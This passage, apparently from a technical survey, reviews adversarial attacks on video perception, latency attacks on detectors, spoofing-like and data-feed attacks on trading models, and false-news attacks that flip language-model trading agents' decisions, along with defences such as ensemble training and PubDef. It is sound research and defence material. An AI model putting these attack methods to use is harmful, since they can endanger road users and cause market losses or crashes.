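On ordinary networks, an attacker who selected pictures carefully did better with FGSM, which computes one gradient per picture, than with PGD, which computes many. This is encouraging for attackers short of time. Mladenovic and colleagues found that PGD often produced a high loss on the surrogate for pictures that then failed to fool the victim, so the surrogate's loss was a poor basis for choosing pictures. On digits, choosing this way was worse than choosing at random.

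VIRTUAL+ may have done so well against the adversarially trained network mostly by picking out pictures that the network would have got wrong anyway. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of unaltered pictures, or about 1,270 of the 10,000 in the test set, and the network attacked here may have been similar.

VIRTUAL+ doesn't save computing time either, because the attacker computes an attack on every item before deciding whether to use it. The mathematics also depends on the items coming in random order, but camera frames don't, since each one resembles the last and an object looks larger as a car approaches it.

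### Recent live attacks on video

Some researchers now design attacks for video from the start. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (2026) describes a physical attack on models that estimate how objects have moved between two frames. The attacker shines infrared light in a changing pattern to make a tracker lose an object. The camera takes a frame at least every 30 milliseconds, and the light has to be in place before the next frame, so the streaming constraint applies.

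The researchers divide the work much as Gong and colleagues did for speech. They first run a slow genetic algorithm offline to find effective light patterns, then train a network on them. During the attack, the lights go off after each frame while the network computes a new pattern and sends it to the lamps. The researchers built the training environment to match the real one, an advantage that an attacker in an unfamiliar place would lack.

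In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026), the attacker finds pedestrians in each frame and covers them with background from clean reference images. The researchers try to keep this fast so that a delay doesn't reveal the attack. They take their limit of 100 milliseconds from a vehicle-communication standard and call 100 to 200 milliseconds near real time. A camera running at 25 frames per second records two to five more frames in 100 to 200 milliseconds, so a near-real-time attack can still fall behind the video.

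An average success rate over frames also doesn't show when an attack works. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) proposes better measures for models that trace an object's outline through a video. A frame counts as "collapsed" if the attack lowers the model's score on it by at least half. The measures are how far into the video the first collapsed frame appears and what share of frames collapse. The researchers also start the attack partway through the video, which is closer to what someone breaking into a live stream would do.

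### Making the victim late

An attacker can also defeat a live system by slowing it down. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls this a latency attack and distinguishes it from attacks on the model's answers. The answers may stay correct, so a monitor that checks only accuracy could miss the attack.

Most latency attacks create extra work inside the system. Older object detectors, for example, produce many overlapping boxes and compare them to remove duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression. The time this takes grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, so false boxes can slow the detector considerably. In models that generate text, the attacker makes the answer longer.

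*VidDoS* (2026) applies the second idea to models that process driving video and answer in text. The attacker adds a universal perturbation to every incoming frame, which makes the model generate long answers. The system can't start its next decision until it has finished the last one, so delays build up. If decisions are due every second but each takes three seconds, the system is 20 seconds behind after ten decisions.

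Some newer detectors don't use non-maximum suppression and take almost the same time on every frame. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can still slow the tracker that processes their output. A tracker compares every new detection with every object it is already following, so false detections add work. Tracks created from false detections also stay in memory for a while and slow the processing of later frames.

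The detector reports a box when its confidence c is above 0.25. A count of such boxes has no useful gradient, so the researchers maximized a smooth version:

Σᵢ σ( 50 · (cᵢ − 0.25) )

where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A box with a confidence of 0.24 counts as 0.38, and one with 0.26 counts as 0.62. A second term spreads the false boxes over the picture so that the tracker treats them as separate objects.

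The researchers computed a universal perturbation for each detector offline, with white-box access, and tested it on new driving videos using a small computer like those built into vehicles. At the usual ε of 8/255, detection and tracking together took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long with a common tracker, ByteTrack, and never missed the 33-millisecond deadline. At 32/255, they took 6.9 times as long with the most affected detector and missed the deadline on 62% of frames. Two other trackers became more than 13 times slower and missed the deadline on every frame.

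A slowdown matters only if it uses up the system's spare time. A system that normally needs 15 of the 33 milliseconds available per frame can take twice as long without missing a deadline. Gu and colleagues list other factors in their survey, including whether delays accumulate, whether the system cuts off long computations, and what it does when a result is late.

When a system combines several models, which model an attacker overloads can matter more than how strong the perturbation is. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) attacks a traffic-monitoring system that sends detected people to one model and detected cars to a licence-plate reader. Reading a plate takes about 32 times as much computation as recognizing a person. False cars multiplied the total computation by 1,254, and false people by only 41. The researchers report that the time per frame in a traffic system of this kind can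 rise from 45 milliseconds to 13.6 seconds.

These figures are hard to apply to real systems, because the five basic systems in the study used untrained models. The researchers also tested a more realistic version of the traffic system, with protections against overload. The attack cut its speed by a factor of about 96, from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs per second. Limiting the queues between the models restored the speed, but only because the system then discarded 96.7% of the detections.

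Limiting the number of detections that reach the tracker had a similar drawback in the TrackFlood experiments. It restored most of the speed, but the tracker also lost real detections when there was no attack, and in a car these may include pedestrians.

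## Attacking trading models through live market data

Every trading program that subscribes to a market data feed receives the same data, so changing the data once can affect many models, whereas a perturbation on a camera feed usually reaches one victim. The attack has to work on unknown models, because trading firms keep theirs secret, and it has to change the data as it arrives, because the attacker can't see future prices.

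Shared data has already misled many traders at once. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. S&P 500 companies lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes, as Wang and Saxena recount in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026).

### How an order reaches every trader's model

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Each offer has a price and a size (the number of shares). The exchange publishes the book, so anyone who places an order changes the data that all the other traders receive.

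Some traders have manipulated market data by hand through spoofing, which means placing orders to fake supply or demand, often intending to cancel them before anyone accepts. The United States banned the practice in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) compare spoofing orders to hand-made adversarial perturbations and try to compute better ones.

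Their models saw each snapshot of the book as a single number, the size-weighted average of the ten best buying prices and ten best selling prices:

SWA = Σ pⱼsⱼ / Σ sⱼ

Here pⱼ is a price and sⱼ is the number of shares at that price. If traders want to buy 1,000 shares at $9.00 and offer to sell 1,000 at $9.02, the average is $9.01. An attacker who offers another 1,000 shares at $9.02 raises it to about $9.013 without changing any price in the book. The attacker could change only the sizes, so the average always stayed between the lowest and highest of the 20 prices.

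The researchers used Nasdaq data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019, with a snapshot every hundredth of a second. Each model took one minute of data, or 6,000 averages, as input and predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. For each stock, the researchers trained a linear classifier, a plain neural network with four hidden layers, and an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network.

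### Simulating the attacker's orders

An order can stay in the book long after the attacker places it. The researchers' simulation adds the order to every later snapshot that includes its price, until someone trades at that price. It then assumes the attacker's order has also executed and removes it. If the attacker places an order 10 seconds into the minute and the next trade at that price comes at 25 seconds, the order alters 1,500 snapshots. The simulation also supplies the gradients that the attack needs.

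Goldblum and colleagues measured the size of an attack in three ways:

- Cost is the loss in value of the attacker's cash and shares over the minute, ignoring transaction fees.
- Capital required is the total value of all the orders, which the attacker would need if every order executed.
- Relative size is the attacker's shares as a percentage of all shares in the book.

The average cost was below $1, because few trades occur within a minute and prices rose about as often as they fell. Individual losses could still be large. If $24,000 of orders executed and the price then moved 1% against the attacker, the loss would be $240. The researchers limited the capital required to $100,000 instead of limiting the cost.

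### Fooling a model that barely beats chance

The first attack was a white-box attack that fitted the orders to each minute of data. The attacker knew the whole minute's data in advance and the correct forecast. The table gives each model's accuracy and the average capital required for a successful attack.

| Stock and model | Unaltered data | Random orders | Attack | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
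| Ford, linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Ford, plain network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 |
| General Electric, linear | 36.4% | 35.0% | 19.5% | $34,513 |
| General Electric, plain network | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 |
| General Electric, LSTM | 35.7% | 33.0% | 20.6% | $12,580 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | $53,805 |
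| Nvidia, plain network | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | $5,327 |

Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, so these models beat chance by at most four percentage points. They can still be relevant, since even profitable forecasting models typically beat simple baselines by only a few points, according to Goldblum and colleagues. But the test data covered only the first hour of trading on four days, or 240 separate minutes per stock. The researchers drew 10,000 overlapping samples from those minutes and calculated the margin of error as if the samples were independent, so the smallest advantages over chance could be luck.

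The low accuracy also makes the comparison with random orders misleading. The researchers conclude that the models are robust to noise, because random orders worth more than $2 million barely lowered their accuracy. But the plain network for Ford was only 3.3 points more accurate than guessing, and random orders lowered its accuracy by 3.4 points, enough to erase that advantage.

The attack pushed accuracy down to 7.2%, far below chance. Noise alone can't do that, so the attack must have steered the forecasts away from the correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that a small set of orders can control such a model's forecasts. It doesn't show that the attack destroyed valuable forecasts, because they had little value to begin with.

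The models for Nvidia stock were much harder to fool. Nvidia shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded about a fifth as often. An attacker can only add whole shares, so even the smallest change to Nvidia's average was relatively large.

### One sequence of orders against several models

To make the attack usable in a live market, the researchers computed universal perturbations from past data and tested each one on all three models. Each perturbation was a fixed sequence of orders, defined by how far each order's price was from the best price. The attacks were targeted, so the attacker did not need to know the correct forecast.

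The table shows the results for Ford. A model counted as fooled if it gave the target forecast for an input from another class that it had previously classified correctly.

| Victim | Orders computed on the linear model | Orders computed on the plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Plain network | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The attacker's orders made up only 0.8% to 1.1% of the shares in the book. The researchers don't report how much these attacks cost in dollars or how much capital they require, so the dollar figures from the white-box attacks don't apply to them.

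The LSTM was the easiest model to fool, although neither sequence was made for it and it had resisted the white-box attack better than the plain network. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that it resisted that attack because its gradients were a poor guide for the attacker. If so, its apparent resistance is weak evidence that it is stable, and an attacker can get around it by using a surrogate with more useful gradients.

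These rates cover only inputs that were correctly classified and outside the target class, which made up about a quarter of all inputs, given accuracy near 36% and three classes of similar size. A rate of 40.5% therefore means that the attack changed roughly one in ten of all forecasts from correct to incorrect. It probably also changed some forecasts that were already wrong, which could be just as useful to an attacker, but the study doesn't count those. The rates also can't be combined to set a limit on how often the attack could fool all the models at once, because each model was right about different inputs.

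A penalty on relative size made the attack much cheaper without weakening it greatly. In one test, the sequence computed without the penalty fooled the victim model on 157 of 341 inputs and made up 3.8% of the order book. With the penalty, the sequence fooled the model on 123 inputs and made up 0.9% of the book.

The resulting order sequences resembled spoofing, although nothing in the optimization specified spoofing. To make a model predict a fall, the attacker placed sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders, which imitated downward momentum.

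### Altering the data feed

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who, without placing any orders, alters the price data that a broker sends to its customers. The attacker could be a dishonest broker, someone who has broken into the broker's systems, or someone who intercepts one customer's connection. An attack through the broker reaches all the customers who use its data.

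The targets were three neural networks with different designs that used 25 minutes of prices and trading volumes to predict whether the price would rise or fall over the next five minutes. Their test accuracy was 65.6% to 68.3%, where chance is 50%, so fooling them is more meaningful than fooling the order-book models.

The attack builds a targeted universal perturbation from past data. The method is similar to the one Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used for photographs, except that each addition must push the forecasts towards a rise. The researchers used 120 samples from three days in January 2018 and tested the perturbations on the following six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or roughly 4 cents for a $141 share.

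With the perturbation, the models predicted a rise for more than 92% of inputs on average, but they would have done so for about half anyway. In a test on 15 stocks in three price groups, the perturbations changed 40% to 44% of all forecasts, or 79% to 88% of those that would otherwise have predicted a fall. This is a high success rate for a fixed perturbation.

Random changes of the same size altered 16% to 18% of forecasts, so these models were fairly sensitive to tiny price changes even without an attacker. The researchers conclude that random noise does not affect the models, because the overall share of predicted rises moved by no more than two percentage points. But that share probably stayed steady because the noise changed about as many forecasts in one direction as in the other.

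Perturbations made on one network worked almost as well on the others. For IBM and Apple shares, they led the other two networks to predict a rise for 93% to 95% of inputs. Nehemya and colleagues attribute this to the data preparation code that all three networks shared, which reduced each 25-minute stretch to 17 numbers. The networks also had the same training data. The result is good evidence about traders who copy the same open-source program, but weaker evidence about firms that develop their own.

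The perturbations gradually became less effective over the six weeks. They were least effective in the fifth week, when the market fell sharply, presumably because it is harder to make a model predict a rise from data that show a crash.

### Defences for a data feed

The researchers tested two kinds of defence and gave the defender the unrealistic advantage of knowing the perturbation. One was a detector trained to recognize altered data. A simple version missed most of it, and a neural network caught more but raised many false alarms. The other was adversarial training. When altered samples made up 40% of the retraining data, the share of predicted rises under attack fell from over 90% to about 70%, but accuracy on unaltered data fell from nearly 70% to just under 60%, which removed about half of the model's advantage over chance.

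Nehemya and colleagues also suggest buying data from several brokers and discarding prices that don't match. This would be expensive for a small trader, and even untampered feeds can differ slightly because of delays. It also wouldn't stop Goldblum and colleagues' attack, because it places real orders in the order book, which every honest broker would report.

### From a wrong forecast to a profit

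Neither study measured whether an attacker could make money. A forecast is only one part of a trading system, and separate execution rules decide whether to trade, how much and at what price. An attacker who doesn't know these rules can't tell whether a changed forecast will lead to a trade.

Apruzzese and Rizvani (2026), in *SAMLAF*, summarize an experiment that traced errors through a complete trading system, which traded 38 stocks using an LSTM's forecasts and earned 25% in a two-year simulation. The researchers slightly altered the price of one stock on one day and let the system continue. Over 60% of the alterations lowered the final return, though the system stayed profitable in the example they show. The rest left the return unchanged or raised it, and the attacker could not know in advance which would happen.

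Another problem is that Goldblum and colleagues added their orders to a recording of the market, where other traders couldn't respond. In a real market, people and programs might cancel their own orders or trade against the attacker's. More elaborate simulators don't necessarily solve this. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) describes simple strategies that earned unrealistic profits by exploiting flaws in a machine-learning market simulator.

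Timing may also matter, because both studies appear to have aligned each perturbation with the start of the victim's input. A live model may make a new forecast every second or minute, each from slightly later data, so a perturbation aligned with one forecast would be misaligned with the next. Some fixed adversarial sounds work at any point in a sentence, which suggests that attackers could train perturbations to work at any position in the market data, but neither study reports doing so.

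The ban on spoofing adds legal risk, though it may be hard to enforce here. Goldblum and colleagues warn that computed orders could be harder to detect than a human spoofer's. Intent may also be unclear. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) points out that a program trained only to maximize profit could learn to manipulate prices without anyone intending it.

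### Language-model traders and shared news

Few researchers have tested attacks on trading systems. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) cites a review of about 7,000 papers from 2013 to 2023 that found only six that did so. Recent work has mostly moved from prices to news, because language models can now read headlines and trade on them. Many trading systems also read the same public news, and an attacker can add to it without breaking into a broker or buying shares.

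Rizvani and colleagues altered headlines on a single day in ways that human readers would not notice. Over a 14-month simulation, the attack lowered a trading system's annual return by 17.7 percentage points in the worst case, but the average loss was about 3.5% of its cumulative returns. The altered headlines also worked on other language models.

Wang and Saxena tested completely false news items, which are not small changes to a real input. Their main trading agent used GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, and made decisions on 15 stocks. False news changed its decision in 62% of trials, compared with 14% for text that tried to override its instructions. They then took the 12 items that worked best on this agent and mixed them into the news given to four models:

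| Model | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% |

Wang and Saxena cite this to support the idea that one false item could push many agents into the same trade. The false news clearly transfers between companies' models, but the separate success rates are consistent with it fooling all of them at once anywhere from 0% to 46% of the time. The researchers also counted any changed decision as a success, so two fooled models could still make different trades.

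Having several agents check the news helped only in some arrangements. When three analysts reported to an agent that combined their views before the trader acted, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 9%. When the analysts debated one another instead, it was 74%.

The same two researchers studied the effect on a whole market in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). Three newer models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, each sold their entire holding after one false headline. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way, the headline caused a crash in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs. Automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the language model did prevent the crash. However, the agents all sold everything within one decision cycle. Agents with different instructions, schedules and holdings would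 probably spread out their sales, which might make the crash smaller or prevent it.

Officials have begun to raise the same concern. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions about AI trading agents to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. Among other things, they asked whether the agents might make correlated decisions. Agents could do so without an attacker if they read the same data and react in the same way.

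## Defence by varied models and by training on other models' attacks

One altered input can fool many models when they share a weakness, so a defender can try to give them different weaknesses. One approach is to train several models together so that their weaknesses overlap less. Another is to train a single model on adversarial examples made for other models, so that attacks from those models no longer transfer to it. An attacker who knows the finished system can still attack the whole system, and each approach lowers accuracy, adds computing time, or does both.

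### A model that learns to weaken its own attacks

Ordinary adversarial training computes each adversarial example on the model being trained. Many-step attacks make this slow for large photographs, so Kurakin and co-authors used a one-step attack to train Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The network resisted one-step attacks well, and because many-step attacks tended to transfer poorly between models, the researchers expected it to resist attacks made on other models too. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that the network was still vulnerable to attacks made on other models.

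The difficulty is that the model's parameters also shape the attack. Training lowers the loss L on x_FGSM, the picture after a one-step attack on that same model. The loss can be low because no permitted change does much harm, which is what the defender wants. It can also be low because

L(x_FGSM) ≪ max L(x′), over all x′ within ε of x

Training can bend the loss surface sharply around each picture, so that the gradient there points in a useless direction. An attack that uses a single gradient then misses changes that are far more harmful than the one it finds. Researchers call this gradient masking.

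Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect by comparing one-step and many-step attacks. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that the many-step attack did. On the adversarially trained version, it reached 7%. The gradients had become misleading rather than smaller, since their average size rose from 0.10 to 0.17.

Taking a small random step before computing the gradient got around this. At an ε of 16/256, it raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack that took two gradient steps and no random step reached only 58.3%, which means that, close to a picture, the network's own gradient was a worse direction to follow than a random one.

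The network also had a higher error rate on one-step examples made with an undefended network, Inception v4 (36.3%), than on those made with the network itself (26.6%). An attacker should not do better with less knowledge, so when this happens in a test, the white-box attack is probably too weak to measure the network's robustness.

### Borrowing attacks from fixed networks

Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its adversarial examples from other networks with fixed parameters, so the model being trained cannot weaken those attacks by changing its own loss surface. For each batch of images, the method picks the source of the adversarial examples at random from the current model and the fixed networks. The defender can compute the fixed networks' gradients in advance.

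The table gives error rates on ImageNet. The last column is the highest error rate across 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

| Network and source of training attacks | Unaltered pictures | One-step attack on the network itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
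| Inception v3, itself and two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, itself and three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, itself and two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Training on other models' attacks helped considerably against transferred attacks. The worst transferred attack added about 15 points to the error rate of Inception ResNet v2 when the network had trained only on its own attacks, and about 7 points when it had also trained on other models' attacks. This additional training raised the error rate on unaltered pictures by 0.4 points for Inception ResNet v2 and by 1.6 to 2.2 points for Inception v3.

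Using a variety of fixed networks helped less than you would expect from the method's name. Adding a third improved Inception v3's worst case by only 0.6 points. It also left Inception v3 weaker against one-step attacks computed on itself, because fewer of its training examples were attacks of that kind. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from using attacks the model cannot influence.

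The method does not stop an attacker with full knowledge. Many-step attacks, and one-step attacks with the random start, caused about as many errors as on networks trained only on attacks computed on themselves. The transfer tests left out the momentum attack that won the 2017 contest. The Inception ResNet network led that contest's first development round, but the team then released it, so attackers could compute gradients on it directly. Moraes's defence added a random distortion of the picture in front of this same network, and its worst case was much better than that of the contest's winner.

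### Pushing the models' gradients apart

A defender can also use varied models. In *TRS*, Yang and colleagues (2021) train several models together so that an attack on one transfers less to the others. Liu and colleagues had already found that attacks transfer between ImageNet networks whose gradients are nearly perpendicular, so perpendicular gradients alone do not prevent transfer.

Yang and colleagues show that the angle is not enough, because transfer also depends on how smooth the models are, meaning how slowly their gradients change from one input to the next. Two models can have perpendicular gradients at a picture and similar ones a short distance away. For a targeted attack whose whole change has a length of at most ε, the probability that it makes both models give the target label obeys

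P ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / ( m − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on unaltered inputs, and m is the target label's smallest loss on any unaltered input. B is the largest gradient size, S is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients, and β is the fastest rate at which a gradient changes.

As a made-up example, suppose both average losses are 0.05, with m = 4, B = 1, ε = 1 and β = 0.5. The bound is 6.7% if the gradients point the same way and 5.6% if they are perpendicular. If β rises to 1.5, the bound for perpendicular gradients becomes 12.6%, so making the models less smooth can raise the bound by more than making their gradients perpendicular lowers it.

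The bound appears to cover an attacker who knows both models, since it does not depend on how the attacker found the change. But it applies only while the denominator is positive, and doubling ε in the first example makes the denominator negative. The bound also uses extremes over all inputs, which probably makes it too loose to give useful numbers for real networks, though it can still guide training.

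For each pair of models, TRS adds this penalty to the usual training loss:

λₐ · |cos(∇L₁, ∇L₂)| + λ_b · max( ‖∇L₁(x̂)‖ + ‖∇L₂(x̂)‖ ), over all x̂ near x

The first term pushes the gradients towards being at right angles to each other. The second keeps them small throughout a neighbourhood of each picture, which makes the models smoother. Without the absolute value, training would push the gradients in opposite directions. Opposite gradients would prevent any change from fooling both linear classifiers in the earlier example, but Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid models that contradict each other about the same picture.

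The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knows the whole ensemble. DVERGE is an earlier method that makes the models depend on different fragile features.

| Ensemble | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 50-step PGD, ε = 0.01 | 50-step PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular gradients only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The first row supports the theory, because the ensemble with perpendicular gradients but no smoothness had no protection against PGD. It would have looked better than TRS, though, if FGSM had been the only attack tested.

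TRS did best against PGD, but the ensemble still got 85% of pictures wrong at an ε of 0.02, or about 5/255. The single adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy against twenty steps of PGD at a larger ε of 8/255. Variety is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial training when the attacker has full knowledge of the models.

On CIFAR-10, TRS kept over 25% accuracy against transferred attacks at an ε of 0.06, while every other ensemble fell below 6%. The test was demanding because a picture counted as misclassified if any of 18 attempts succeeded. On handwritten digits, TRS kept over 85% at an ε of 0.4, and the next best ensemble kept 20.2%. But digits are unusually easy to defend. Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding every pixel to black or white gives robustness similar to that of adversarial training.

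### One perturbation, many chosen labels

Yang and colleagues considered one picture and several models. Fort (2023) asked in *Multi-attacks* how many pictures a single perturbation could control, each with its own target label. One pattern might make a model label a cat as a tree, a tortoise as a plane and a house as a dinosaur. The attack is more ambitious than an untargeted universal perturbation, but the attacker has to know all the pictures in advance.

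Fort minimized the average loss over all the pictures while changing only the shared pattern. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet then assigned every picture its chosen label in batches of up to about 160. The changes were large compared with the usual limit of 8/255.

Fort used a simple model to estimate how many regions with a confident label surround each picture. If each of C labels is equally likely in a region, a random perturbation gives n pictures their chosen labels with probability (1/C)ⁿ, so each picture needs about Cⁿ regions around it for such a perturbation to exist. With a thousand labels and a hundred pictures, that is 10³⁰⁰ regions. Fort concludes that no defender could add all the adversarial examples to the training data. But adversarial training doesn't require listing them all, because each training example also changes the model's answers nearby. The networks in his experiments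 also had no defence.

Fort trained ten small networks that differed only in their starting parameters, then attacked the averaged output of some or all of them. As more networks were averaged, the attack controlled fewer of 128 pictures after 500 steps. Averaging made the attack harder but didn't prevent it, because the attacker knew every network. Using ten networks also takes ten times the computation for each picture.

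Goodfellow and colleagues found almost no protection when they averaged twelve networks. This is probably compatible with Fort's result. An attacker with one picture can adjust thousands of pixels and has few conditions to meet, so extra networks make little difference. Fort's attacker had to make the same adjustments work on other pictures too, which left much less freedom to fool extra networks.

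### Ensembles built by transforming the input

Transforming the training pictures is another way to get varied models. One defence combined 72 networks, each trained on pictures transformed in a different way, such as by shifting, rotating or blurring them. Its designers reported that it withstood attackers who knew everything about it. Liao, Fang and colleagues tested this kind of ensemble on handwritten digits in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020).

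Fourteen of the transformations were reversible, such as shifts, flips and quarter turns, and 58 were irreversible. With a reversible transformation, an attacker can transform the picture, compute a perturbation and then undo the transformation. PGD examples made on a network trained with one reversible transformation fooled a network trained with another about 60% of the time. Examples made on the network most useful to the attacker, which had trained on digits shifted up and to the left, lowered the majority-vote accuracy of all 14 networks from 99.7% to 16.7%.

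DeepFool is an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools one network. When the researchers made DeepFool examples on a network outside the ensemble, majority voting still classified 99.5% of them correctly. They then designed an adaptive attack, which repeatedly computes a perturbation for each network it hasn't yet fooled and combines the results. When this attack used DeepFool to compute the perturbations, accuracy fell to 15.7%. Some of the drop comes from the adaptive attack's larger limit on changes, which was up to 30% of a picture's overall size, about twice what DeepFool had used on its own.

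An attack designed with knowledge of the defence can still be weak, depending on how it combines perturbations. With PGD inside the adaptive attack, averaging the perturbations left accuracy at 15.3%, while taking the largest value at each pixel left it at 90.4%.

Ensembles of irreversible transformations kept an accuracy of around 50% against PGD examples made on a network trained on unaltered digits. Going from 14 networks to 56 made little difference. Liao, Fang and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from the transformations, not the number of networks. The 50% figure may overstate the protection, because their adaptive attacks cannot run on irreversible transformations. Attackers can sometimes replace such a step with a smooth approximation, as Cao and colleagues did for lidar.

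### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Security researchers now expect a defence to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed for that defence with knowledge of how it works. These attacks should use enough steps and restarts that adding more would not help. Tramèr and colleagues also advise always testing attacks transferred from other models, because a defence that only masks its gradients may look strong until it is tested this way.

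Defences have a poor record under this standard. Liao, Fang and colleagues cite a study that examined 13 defences from 2019 and broke all of them, mostly with many-step attacks such as PGD. In 2025, researchers similarly found that defences tested only on fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones.

### PubDef: defending only against public models

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) choose not to defend against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Their defender keeps the model's parameters secret and uses other measures against repeated queries. They assume that the attacker cannot train a surrogate and instead downloads a public model, runs a known attack on it and sends the result to the victim.

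They describe the contest as a game. The attacker chooses a public model and an attack method, and the defender chooses a model. The defender's score is that model's accuracy on the altered pictures.

In the simple version, the defender trains one specialized model against each pair and chooses among them at random. If there are two such models, each 95% accurate against its own attack and 51% accurate against the other, choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected accuracy of 73% against either attack. In the real game, with four public models and PGD, the best expected accuracy was 73.0%.

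In the second version, the defender trains a single model on all the attacks. Against the same four attacks, this model was 90.4% to 96.3% accurate. Training on varied attacks helped far more than having varied models to choose from. The researchers have no efficient way to find the best strategy in this version, so they use a simple one, which usually picks one of the attacks at random at each training step.

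Choosing the public models well mattered more than using many. The team sorted them by training method: ordinary training, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel, adversarial training with a limit on the overall change, and training to withstand noise and similar damage. On CIFAR-10 they used one model from each group. Leaving out either of the last two groups lowered accuracy under attack by about 30%. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by about one point and lowered normal accuracy by about as much.

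Each cell below gives accuracy on unaltered pictures, then accuracy under the most successful of 264 transferred attacks, which were made with 24 public models and 11 methods. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained network of the same design | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
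| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% / 66.7% | 63.9% / 39.1% | – |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef beat the other defences on both measures, and on CIFAR-10 it lost almost no accuracy on unaltered pictures. TRS with adversarial training requires training several networks, but it improved little on a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10 the two did about equally well, and on CIFAR-100 TRS gained 6 points under attack but lost 5 on unaltered pictures. The team lacked the computing resources to train TRS on ImageNet, while PubDef needs about half the computation of ordinary adversarial training over 50 passes through the data.

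PubDef trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks. Accuracy under the worst of the others was 1.7 points lower on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. The researchers suspect that transferred attacks resemble one another more than people had assumed, in which case a defender doesn't have to anticipate each one.

The figures may still be somewhat optimistic, because they assume that the attacker uses the same pair for every picture. Someone who could try several pairs on each picture would do at least as well. Attacks on ensembles of four public models left 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and were weaker than the best attack on one model, but the team only averaged the models' outputs and left more advanced ensemble attacks, including the Common Weakness Attack, to later work.

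When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, PGD reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%. An attack using 1,000 queries reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained network. Adding random noise raised PubDef's accuracy under the query attack to 79.8% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 96.1% to 88.9%, which removed about two thirds of its lead over adversarial training. PubDef is therefore useful for a model that its owner can keep secret and shield from queries, but of little use for one that ships inside a product, where someone can extract the parameters.

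### When the attacker has a better surrogate

Even if its parameters stay secret, PubDef depends on the attacker having no better surrogate than the public models. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could collect data, label it by paying people or querying the victim, and train a private surrogate. Such an attacker could also use PubDef's published method and the same public models to build a model closely resembling the victim.

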